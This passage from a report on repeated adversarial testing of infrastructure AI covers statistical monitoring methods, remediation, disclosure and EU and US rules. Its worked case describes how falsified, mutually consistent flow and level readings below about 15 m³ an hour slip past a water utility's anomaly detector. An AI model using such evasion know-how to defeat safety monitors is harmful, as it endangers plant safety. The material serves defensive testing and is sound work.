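With b = 0.5, quarterly tests take 90 × 1.5 = 135 days on average, and weekly tests take 10.5.

| Chance of detection per round | Every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 days | 18 days | 4.3 days |
| 50% | 135 days | 45 days | 10.5 days |
| 10% | 855 days | 285 days | 66.5 days |

Improving tests can help as much as running them more often. With quarterly tests that each have a 25% chance of finding a given vulnerability (b = 0.25), the mean time to detection is 315 days. Testing twice as often reduces it to 157.5 days, while doubling b reduces it to 135. The utility should therefore consider whether its tests could catch more before it runs them more often.

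Some vulnerabilities take much longer than the mean to find. With b = 0.5, one in eight goes undetected through three rounds. If the utility tests quarterly, it will find such a vulnerability no sooner than 270 days after it appears, and the time needed for repair adds to the exposure.

The formula assumes that the vulnerability persists, that somebody reads the results at once and that b is the same in every round. If a change caused the vulnerability, a test triggered by that change removes the initial wait. The least realistic assumption is that each round gives an independent chance of detection. If the planted cases never include someone crawling at dusk, repeating them every week will not reveal that the cameras miss such people.

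Suppose the suite always catches half of all new vulnerabilities and never catches the other half. The average value of b is still 0.5, but weekly tests find the first half after 3.5 days on average and never find the rest, so the formula's 10.5 days would be badly misleading. If a yearly outside red team has an independent 50% chance of finding each vulnerability the suite misses, the mean time to detection for those vulnerabilities is 365 × 1.5 ≈ 548 days, and running the weekly suite daily would not shorten it.

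### False alarms from repeated testing

Frequent testing also creates more chances for bad luck to look like a real problem. At a 5% significance level, a test wrongly signals a change in 5% of rounds when nothing has changed. Over 12 independent monthly rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If the utility tests ten cameras separately, it makes 120 such comparisons a year and is almost certain to get a false alarm.

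Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that tests at a 5% level run for at least 20 rounds on average before the first false alarm, if earlier results do not raise the chance of a later false alarm. Without that condition, the guaranteed average falls to 10.5 rounds. Reusing the same recordings or comparing every month with one unlucky baseline could violate that condition.

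The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 rounds, each is tested at about the 0.4% level, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%. But this makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose the cameras normally miss 5% of intruders and testers stage 40 approaches a month. At the 5% level, five misses in a month would trigger an investigation. At the stricter level, it would take seven. If the true miss rate doubled to 10%, the chance of triggering an investigation in any one month would be 37% at the 5% level but only 10% at the stricter level.

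### Adding up evidence over several rounds

Judging each month separately throws away useful information. Three slightly bad months in a row may be more worrying than one very bad one. A control chart tracks results over time and signals when they move outside the range that engineers expect. The simplest kind looks only at the latest result. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one round to the next:

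Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here Xᵢ is the number of misses in round i, μ₀ is the normal number and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero and never goes below it. When it reaches a limit H, the engineers investigate.

For the cameras, μ₀ is 2 misses in 40. The utility most wants to notice a doubling to 4, so it sets K = 1, half the increase. Each month it adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts 3, which is μ₀ + K. The limit H is 5.

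| Month | Misses in 40 | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| February | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| March | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| April | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| May | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| June | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| July | 4 | +1 | 5: investigate |

No month reached seven misses, so the strict single-month rule would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 20 years on average and take about five months to detect a doubled miss rate. The strict single-month rule would raise a false alarm about once every 25 years, but take ten months to detect the doubling.

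CUSUM is an old method, so utilities do not need to invent their own version. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is a standard that covers both measured data and pass-or-fail results. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies a variant to escalator faults. The variant detected a shift towards shorter fault-free and repair times by the 16th observation, while a chart that used each observation separately never raised an alarm.

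Recent work also applies these charts to AI. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses one to detect drift in an image classifier, and *KAISEN* (2026) tests different alarm limits on medical risk models. In 48 simulated runs with a planted shift, the lowest limit detected 41 shifts after an average of 1.5 test periods, but raised 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit reduced false alarms to 11, but also reduced detections to 38 and increased the average delay to 2.9 periods. The utility faces the same trade-off and should choose its limit before the first alarm, when nobody has an interest in calling a bad result normal.

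A CUSUM also depends on an accurate baseline. If the cameras had missed 7.5% of intruders from the start, the chart above would soon signal a change that never happened. A first round of 40 approaches is too small to rule out a miss rate that high.

A sequential test works differently. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the testing continues and whenever someone looks at the results. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a bet against the claim that the error rate is acceptable. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each result multiplies it by

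1 + λ(z − ε)

where ε is the acceptable error rate, z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the wealth reaches 1/δ, the test raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is then at most δ.

Suppose the utility accepts a miss rate of 5%, sets λ to 2 and stages one approach each night. A detection multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a miss multiplies it by 2.9. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. With δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

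If the cameras miss people on nights 3, 7 and 9, the wealth is about 13 after the ninth night and falls to 8.5 by the 13th. A fourth miss, on night 14, raises it to 24.7, and the engineers can conclude that the miss rate has exceeded 5%. They do not have to choose the number of nights in advance, and checking every morning does not weaken the result. With an ordinary significance test, stopping as soon as the result looked bad would produce too many false alarms.

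The drawback of this protection is that the test can be slow to catch a late deterioration. After 50 detections in a row, the wealth is only about 0.005, and it would take eight consecutive misses to raise an alarm. A CUSUM is better at catching a late deterioration because its total never falls below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. The utility could use a CUSUM for routine rounds and a sequential test to check whether a newly updated model meets its target.

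Published work does not always use the methods that the theory calls for. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains why repeated checks need such methods, but its own evaluation uses simple thresholds.

### Dividing a fixed test budget

The utility will never have enough testers to do all this testing on every system. Suppose it can run 72 rounds a year. It might first set aside 12 for red-team campaigns and unplanned changes, then divide the other 60 among its detector, assistant and cameras.

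The detection-time formula suggests how. Let r be the number of new vulnerabilities a system develops each year, and c the harm that each causes per undetected day. With n rounds a year, the interval T is 365/n days, so the expected yearly harm is

r · c · (365/n) · (1/b − 1/2)

If b and the cost of a round are the same for every system, total harm is smallest when n is proportional to √(r · c). The utility can estimate r from its record of changes and use a rough score for c. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes b = 0.5.

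| System | Harm score c | New vulnerabilities a year r | √(r · c) | Rounds a year | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | 9 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 18 days |
| Maintenance assistant | 2 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 27 days |
| Fence cameras | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 55 days |

The assistant gets more rounds than the cameras despite its lower harm score, because it changes more often. This division reduces the expected harm by about 14% compared with 20 rounds each. Dividing the rounds in direct proportion to r · c would be no better than an equal split, because it would leave the cameras with only about four rounds a year.

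The square root also reduces the effect of bad guesses. If the engineers overestimate a system's harm score by a factor of four, its weight only doubles. If a round costs four times as much for one system as for another, the more expensive system's weight should be halved. A system that could cause a disaster needs a minimum number of rounds regardless of the formula, since an average can hide a rare but unacceptable loss.

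The utility then has to choose the size of each round. Suppose a new vulnerability makes a previously reliable detector miss 5% of planted faults, and any miss counts as a finding. A round of m independent faults detects the vulnerability with probability b = 1 − 0.95ᵐ. With 365 planted faults a year, the utility could plant one a day, 14 every two weeks or 59 every 59 days. The mean times to detection are about 20, 20 and 33 days, respectively.

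Fortnightly rounds are therefore about as fast as daily ones and need far fewer set-ups. Larger rounds are slower, but one with no failures puts an upper bound of 5% on the system's failure rate at that moment, compared with 19% for 14 tests with no failures. A sensible compromise is to run small rounds throughout the year and a large one before any decision that depends on the failure rate, such as whether to let the assistant close work orders.

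## From a finding to a fix

Suppose that on 5 October the utility's testers find a slow change that its anomaly detector misses. Water enters a storage tank 10 m³ an hour faster than it leaves. The tank has an area of 200 m², so the level rises 5 cm an hour. Working on a copy of recorded data, the testers gradually raise the outlet flow reading and hold the level reading almost steady. The two false readings agree, and no alarm sounds. With 60 cm of free space, the real tank would overflow after 12 hours.

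### Reproducing the miss

A second engineer repeats the test with the same model version and threshold. She first plants a large, obvious fault by the same route to check that planted readings reach the detector, because one that never arrived would also look like a miss. She then plants the slow change in 20 different recordings, from quiet nights to busy mornings, because a trained autoencoder would give the same output every time if she replayed a single recording. The detector misses the change in 17 of the 20.

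She then looks for the limits of the weakness. At 15 m³ an hour, the detector catches all 20 changes within an hour. She also tests older versions of the model. Version 12 caught 18 of the 20 slow changes, but version 13, which entered service on 2 March, caught only 4. The vulnerability probably dates from the retraining that produced version 13, so the engineers should search the logs since 2 March for signs that someone has already exploited it.

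### What stands behind the detector

The severity of the miss depends on what else would keep the tank from overflowing. A float switch 10 cm below the overflow stops the inlet pump when the water reaches that level.

| Protection behind the detector | What happens to the tank | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch with its own wiring to the pump | The pump stops after 10 hours and the tank does not overflow | Repair at the next planned update |
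| Float switch that works through the same controller as the two sensors | An attacker who controls the controller can disable the switch, and the tank overflows after 12 hours | Contain today |
| No switch, but someone reads a gauge on the tank once a day | If the change starts at a random time, there is a 50% chance of a reading before the overflow | Contain today |

At this utility, the switch works through the shared controller. It would protect the tank if the two sensors malfunctioned, but not if an attacker had taken over the controller. The engineers should therefore judge the severity separately for each cause.

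The physical consequence of a miss matters as much as the protection against it. If a detector misses an overflow of clean water, a road might flood, but a similar miss in chlorine dosing could make people ill. Human checks count as protection only if staff make them. An operator who trusts the detector may glance at a steady level on the screen and never walk to the tank.

### Scoring the finding

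Security teams commonly rate software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 maintained by the industry body FIRST. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the basic score combines how easy an attack is with how much it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the detector, an assessor might decide that the attacker needs access to a neighbouring network, some privileges and favourable conditions, and that the attack seriously affects only integrity. The standard weights then give

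8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 + 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 1.18 + 3.60 = 4.78

which CVSS rounds up to 4.8, a "medium" score. It would be the same for a decorative fountain. The utility can adjust for its own circumstances by rating the importance of integrity, which moves the score between 3.0 and 6.6. Even the highest of these is still "medium". Version 4.0 improves on this by letting assessors record a danger to human safety.

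CVSS also has no metric for attack success rate, so a miss in 17 of 20 recordings can get the same score as a miss in 2 of 20. And it assumes an attacker, which makes it a poor fit for drift or a badly calibrated sensor.

Newer proposals for AI fill some of these gaps. A 2025 draft of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, averages a CVSS score with a second score for traits such as autonomy, tool use and memory. It then adjusts the result for how actively attackers exploit the flaw. This method suits an agent that can close work orders, but it could lead the utility to underestimate a flaw in its detector, which has almost none of those traits. The water would rise just as fast, but if the detector scored 1 out of 10 for the traits, averaging that with its CVSS score of 4.8 would give 2.9.

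Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws comes closer to what an operator needs, because it bases the severity of a manipulated answer on how the product uses that answer. But Microsoft wrote it for its own products, and it has no entry for a float switch. The utility could use CVSS when it talks to vendors and set its own priorities with a plain sentence about the consequence, such as "the tank overflows after 12 hours unless someone reads the gauge".

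### Containment and possible remedies

The utility should contain the danger before a repair is ready. On 6 October, it starts sending someone to read the gauge every six hours. The worst change that the detector can miss is just under 15 m³ an hour, which raises the water by almost 45 cm between readings and leaves about two hours to act. The utility could choose this interval sensibly only because the engineer had searched for the limits of the weakness. CISA similarly suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel.

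The exposure time ends with the first gauge reading, 218 days after version 13 entered service. The engineers then compare the possible remedies.

| Remedy | Use against this finding | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Compare the outlet flow with the outlet pump's power use | Covers only that relation, and a worn pump can trigger false alarms |
| Reduced permissions | Stop contractors' accounts from changing the sensors' settings | Calibration takes longer, and the detector's weakness remains |
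| Changed threshold | Raise an alarm at a smaller reconstruction error | More false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore |
| Retraining | Train on data that better represents slow filling | Takes weeks, and the new model may miss other faults |
| Model replacement | Buy or build a different kind of detector | Needs a full new evaluation and has unfamiliar weaknesses |
| Rollback | Return to version 12 | Quick, but restores old faults and may no longer fit the plant |
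| Fallback | Switch the detector off and rely on conventional alarms | Loses everything that the detector does catch |

Rolling back to version 12 may help because it caught 18 of the 20 changes, but it could also bring back the problem that led the utility to retrain the model in March. Perhaps a new housing estate had made version 12 raise false alarms every night. Rollback also works only if someone has kept the old model with its settings and threshold. CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state and to know when to restore a system from a backup.

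The engineers decide to move the float switch to its own wiring and to change how the detector averages its errors. The fallback would be the wrong choice here because the detector's other alarms still work and the gauge readings cover the gap, but it would be appropriate if the detector's output controlled the inlet pump directly.

### A repair that breaks something else

In normal operation, the detector's reconstruction error averages about 4 but fluctuates so much from minute to minute that the alarm threshold for a one-minute average has to be 15. The slow change raises the error to only about 9, because the false readings are consistent with each other and only slightly inconsistent with the pump's power use. Averaging over an hour smooths out the fluctuations, so the engineers can lower the threshold to 7. The detector now catches 19 of the 20 slow changes. It takes at least 36 minutes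 to raise an alarm, by which time the water has risen 3 cm.

If the engineers reran only those 20 cases, they would close the finding and create a new one. Suppose a valve fault lasts two minutes and raises the error to 60. The old one-minute average would catch it easily. The hourly average is

(2 × 60 + 58 × 4) / 60 ≈ 5.9

which is below 7, so no alarm sounds. When the engineers run the full regression suite, the repaired detector misses 11 brief faults that it used to catch.

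They solve this by running both averages together and raising an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. This catches the 11 brief faults again, but false alarms increase from two a week to three, and the operators have to agree that they can handle the extra one. The change did not alter the model's weights. Retraining could have affected many more cases in ways that are harder to explain, so running the full suite is even more important after retraining.

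The engineers also test the detector on 20 recordings that they did not use to design the repair, and it catches 18 of the changes. Two misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%, so the gauge readings should continue until the float switch has its own wiring and has stopped the pump in a test.

### Flaws that no patch removes

An attacker who also falsified the pump's power reading could probably get past the repaired detector. If the engineers added another comparison, the attacker could falsify another sensor. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI have no known fix. Their main example is evasion attacks on image classifiers, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress. By contrast, a small code change often removes an ordinary software vulnerability.

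Conventional security has a few similar problems. Engineers consider Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, impossible to patch in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks of the internet, is insecure but too entrenched to replace. According to Sinha and colleagues, the industry responds in these cases by patching specific attacks where it can, making other attacks harder to carry out and adding layers of defence.

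They recommend the same approach for AI, and suggest recording an unpatchable flaw as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Software security already makes this distinction with two public lists, CWE for types of weakness and CVE for individual vulnerabilities in products. The utility would make two entries. It can close the first, "misses slow changes in the level and outlet flow of this tank", once the repair and the new wiring have passed their tests. The second, "false readings that agree with each other can pass", stays open with an owner and a review date. The test for this second entry also changes, and now checks that the float switch stops the pump even if the detector raises no alarm.

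*From Firewalls to Frontiers* is a position paper and does not measure how many AI flaws are unpatchable. Google's work on Gemini supports the distinction between classes of attack and specific attacks, since training nearly eliminated one kind of prompt injection but others still worked. "Unpatchable" also describes the model, not necessarily the whole system. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls.

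The hope in the paper that AI is not yet locked into insecure designs is less convincing for infrastructure, because a utility may keep a controller with built-in AI for 15 years or more, long after researchers have found a better design.

### When the vendor owns the model

The utility could choose its own remedy because it trained the detector itself. If it had bought one from a vendor, it might not be able to retrain the detector, inspect its weights or even confirm which version was running. The vendor might also respond to a finding by saying that the product works as designed, as Omnilert did after its software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The purchase contract should therefore specify how findings will be handled.

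Test rights need to cover deliberate attacks, because some software licences forbid security testing or publishing the results. The utility should ask for a test copy of the version in service and for permission to share findings with CISA and other customers. CISA would also accept proof that the vendor regularly audits its own security. Such audits are useful but can't cover the utility's sensors, settings and wiring.

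Thirty days' notice of an update is of little use unless the old version remains available during that time. If it does, the utility could run both versions on the same cases and refuse the new one if it performs worse.

Repair deadlines are harder to write for AI than for ordinary software. A vendor can promise a new model within 60 days, but not that it will resist every attack. A workable clause might require the vendor to give advice on containment within five days and deliver a new version within 60. That version would have to catch at least 18 of 20 planted slow changes and pass every case that the current version passes. The utility should keep some of those cases secret from the vendor. CISA's guidance recommends contract terms on AI features and, for cloud services, on incident response and audits, but it sets no repair deadlines.

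The operator's ability to switch off the AI matters most when a vendor is slow. If a repair takes 60 days but the utility can bypass the detector in one, it can cut the exposure to a single day. The utility also needs to test the switch, because the AI feature may share a device with the control software, and turning off the AI could stop the control software too.

A small utility may have little power to change a large vendor's standard contract, but it can choose between vendors. In July 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced a guide, written with CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands, on setting up a programme to receive vulnerability reports. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* advises water utilities to consider during procurement whether a supplier has a published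 disclosure policy, timely CVE records and open advisories. A supplier with none of these is unlikely to respond well to a vulnerability report about a learned model.

### Where to report an AI vulnerability in late 2026

The utility would normally report a flaw in a purchased product to the vendor first. It can also ask CISA to coordinate disclosure. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers industrial control systems as well as ordinary IT. It aims for CISA, the vendor and the person who found the flaw to publish at the same time. Reports go through VINCE, an online platform.

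Some AI findings may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. US law, as quoted in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, defines a security vulnerability as an attribute that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". A detector's failure to catch falsified readings may fit this definition, but a failure caused by customers using more water probably does not. If the utility trained the model on its own data, a public advisory would help nobody else, but a weakness in a vendor's design could affect all of the vendor's customers.

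Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse, is not well suited to the detector's flaw. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it is meant for software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered, whereas people discovered this flaw in an AI model. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, and Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that utilities and banks would be among its users. It screens reports and removes duplicates, while VINCE remains CISA's main tool for managing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

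Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. It could still help the utility do this for the ordinary software around its detector.

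CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, is a better match. It explains how organisations can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, and CISA was still recommending it to OT operators in December 2025. The playbook predates Gold Eagle and ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils through which CISA now exchanges information with infrastructure operators (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*), so the utility should confirm its contacts before it needs them. It should check separately whether an actual attack would trigger a legal duty to report.

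The legal protection for sharing is also temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the law lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. In early November 2026, it was due to expire on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version. A utility that plans to share a finding in mid-December should ask its lawyers whether the protection still applies.

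CISA's role is uncertain too. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the new group had left CISA out, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

### Publishing a flaw that will remain

People who disclose a flaw usually expect it to be fixed. The finder keeps it secret for a time, the vendor issues a patch, and customers learn from the publication that they should install it. If no patch is possible, publication may mainly help attackers. The tests of MELON showed that attacks can be more successful when the attacker knows how a defence works.

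Secrecy also has risks. Suppose 200 utilities use the same detector, and 150 of them could wire their float switches separately within a month if they knew about its weakness. Keeping the weakness secret protects the other 50 only until an attacker finds it independently, and then all 200 are exposed. If all 200 are told privately, the weakness is also unlikely to stay secret for long.

Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties for such flaws, especially in openly available models, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. More time makes sense if operators use it to install protection. The timeline still needs an end date, or a vendor could call any awkward flaw unpatchable and never tell its customers. CISA's policy already allows the agency to disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive vendor,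 even if no fix exists.

For the detector, a reasonable plan would be to warn the affected utilities privately, give them perhaps 90 days to install independent protection, and then publish a notice. The notice could say that the product may miss slow changes in related sensors and that tanks need a separately wired switch. It could leave out the exact rate of change, the sensors involved and the names of the utilities, which would help an attacker more than an operator. A competent attacker might work out the rate from the notice, but would still have to get past the switch.

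## What is required and what operators do

So far, the invented utility has tested its AI voluntarily. As of late 2026, the main EU and US rules do not clearly require a water utility to attack its own AI on a schedule. Some binding rules require an evaluation before use or monitoring afterwards. Others require repeated active tests, but regulators wrote them with conventional equipment in mind.

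The table compares the EU's AI Act; CIP-010, a security standard for the North American power grid; guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in OT; and an AI security baseline from ETSI, a European standards organisation.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Evaluation before use | Monitoring in service | Active tests in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for most infrastructure AI | Yes | Yes | No schedule, but a substantial change needs a new assessment |
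| CIP-010 | Binding for the more important control systems of the grid | Yes, for some new equipment | Yes, of changes in configuration | Yes, for conventional weaknesses |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Advice | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Regular red teaming, as one item in an example |
| ETSI baseline | Voluntary standard | Yes | Yes | After major updates |

### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk in the EU

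Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that can qualify. For infrastructure, the list covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether an AI system in critical infrastructure is classified as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May 2026, and lawyers have emphasised different parts of them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once, starting with being intended for use as a safety component. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk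 AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The second route can include systems that seem unrelated to safety.

The invented utility's anomaly detector probably qualifies, since it warns of overflows and the Act's introductory recitals give monitoring water pressure as an example. A model that sets the chlorine dose could qualify by the second route, even if the vendor sold it as a way to save chemicals. The fence cameras are a harder case because they protect the site more than the process. An assistant that only searches manuals probably doesn't qualify. The recitals also exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so software that monitors the utility's network for hackers would not qualify.

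The second route matters because the first gives vendors an incentive to describe their products as efficiency tools. The guidelines were still a draft in May, so a utility should check the final wording before relying on either reading.

### What the AI Act requires after deployment

Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The utility trained its own detector, so it would be both the provider and the user.

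Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, security measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause errors. This covers much of what the utility's testers look for, but Article 15 requires a result without setting how often to test. Article 9 explicitly requires testing during development and, in any event, before the system enters service.

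A regulator could reasonably argue that only retesting can show whether a detector still resists poisoning. A provider could reply that the Act's drafters would have set a testing schedule if they had wanted one.

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure AI, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A change that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. Routine retraining could therefore happen without a reassessment, even though retraining made the utility's detector miss slow changes in the tank.

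Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. Users may supply some of the data. A provider could include planted cases in its monitoring plan, but the article does not require them.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as injury or serious damage to property. If the utility's testers find that the detector misses 17 of 20 planted changes, the provider does not have to report it unless the tank then overflows and, for example, badly damages a neighbour's house. The authorities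 will therefore hear about vulnerabilities mostly after they have caused harm, unless providers share their test results voluntarily.

The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing on them. This testing could make the language model behind the maintenance assistant safer, but it does not cover the utility's documents, tools and permissions.

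### The new EU dates

These duties were due to start applying to infrastructure AI on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review, the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU product safety law.

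Steptoe says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15. The monitoring and incident duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but the rule that makes a system high-risk is in Section 1, so those duties presumably won't apply to any system until the delay ends.

Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. The Act's 2024 text exempts high-risk AI already in use when the rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly, but requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2030. A privately owned utility that installed a detector in 2027 and left its design unchanged might never have to comply. Unfortunately, this gives operators a reason to leave old models unchanged, even though the oldest models are the most likely to have drifted.

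### Grid rules that require tests but overlook AI

The clearest American requirement for repeated testing is in the power sector. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes security standards for the bulk power system, and a federal regulator makes them binding in the United States. One of these standards, CIP-010, requires operators to assess medium- and high-impact control systems for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, which can be done on paper. For high-impact systems, such as those in major control centres, operators must also do an active assessment at least every 36 months where technically feasible. They can use a test environment or, with precautions, the live system. They must then record a plan for dealing with what they find, including a completion date.

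CIP-010 doesn't exempt AI systems, but it suits them poorly. The standards mainly apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they may not cover a model that forecasts the next day's load. An assessment usually looks for weaknesses such as open network ports and missing patches, which an assessor can find without testing how a detector responds to false readings. Operators must also track changes to software, ports and patches, but the standard does not list model weights or alarm thresholds.

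Active assessments every 36 months are also infrequent. If each one had a 50% chance of catching a new weakness in a learned model, finding it would take 54 months on average. For most such weaknesses the chance is probably close to zero, because nobody is looking for them.

Federal rules require nuclear plants to test their intrusion alarms every week. By contrast, a 2018 law requires US community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience, including risks to their computer systems, every five years. It does not require them to test AI systems by attacking them.

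### What the American guidance recommends

CISA and its partners "encourage" operators to act on the joint guidance of December 2025, but a utility that ignores it breaks no law. The guidance can still acquire some legal force. A vendor has to comply with any parts that a utility writes into a purchase contract, and after an accident a court might ask why a utility had disregarded well-known advice.

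The guidance's summary of its third principle tells operators to "continuously test and evaluate AI models", but its section on testing describes the steps from test equipment to production and says little about what should follow. The next chapter lists regular red teaming as one of six items in an example of how to monitor a predictive maintenance system. The guidance gives no interval, number of attempts or acceptable failure rate for the red teaming. It also tells operators to validate their systems' performance continuously and hold regular audits, but they could do both without simulating any attacks.

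CISA acknowledges a related gap in technical standards, which it describes as broadly designed for office IT and not OT. It nevertheless points operators to ETSI's work, including the voluntary baseline *TS 104 223*. The baseline calls for security testing before deployment, continued monitoring of logs for unexpected behaviour, and repeat security testing after a major update, as though the update were a new model. Retesting after updates comes closest to continuous testing, but it does not address changes in the plant while the model stays the same.

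A more suitable American document may be on the way. In April 2026, NIST announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will apply its voluntary framework for AI risk to these sectors. In the concept note, Sheh and Stanley promise to emphasise "adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages", which ought to include the years in service. They also want to help operators state their requirements in terms that vendors can act on, and to account for old equipment and limited resources. By June, NIST's page for the *Concept Note* offered membership of a discussion group but no draft profile, so operators cannot yet tell whether the profile will recommend specific tests.

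Since September 2026, US agencies have also been told to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". A search for newer federal guidance therefore needs both terms, even when the subject is an ordinary anomaly detector.

### What followed the federal risk assessments

Good guidance on what to test first would need an estimate of which failures are most likely and most harmful. In early 2024, before DHS published its guidelines, the US government tried to produce such an estimate for each infrastructure sector. GAO reviewed the 17 resulting assessments that December.

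Of the 17, sixteen listed ways to reduce the risks, including testing and validation, backup systems and kill switches. Seven partly linked these measures to particular risks, and ten did not link them at all. An operator could learn from them that testing was a good idea, but not which AI system to test first or which failures to look for.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and a lack of data about its use. The DHS template was also at fault, because it did not include instructions to estimate how likely each harm was. DHS improved the template in August 2024, agreed with GAO that the template still had gaps, and planned to fill them by 31 March 2025.

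DHS missed that date. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026, with a new target of 31 March 2027. DHS explained that the government had paused an earlier policy on infrastructure security while it reviewed the whole field, and that agencies would need more time after the review. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required yearly assessments. The 2024 review is too old to show what the agencies know about AI risks, but the two-year delay suggests that operators should not wait for a federal ranking before setting their own priorities.

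### How many operators test their AI

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Takepoint Research, an analyst firm, published in July 2026. Nozomi Networks (2026) reported that just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI against manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise. Only 7.6% were very confident in these controls because they had been tested. If both figures are shares of all respondents, about one in five of those with controls had this confidence.

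The 7.6% is not the share of operators who test their AI, because those who tested it and found serious weaknesses would presumably not be very confident and so would not be counted. The figure also doesn't show whether the tests were repeated, who did them or how hard they were. A single scan before installation might have been enough for some respondents.

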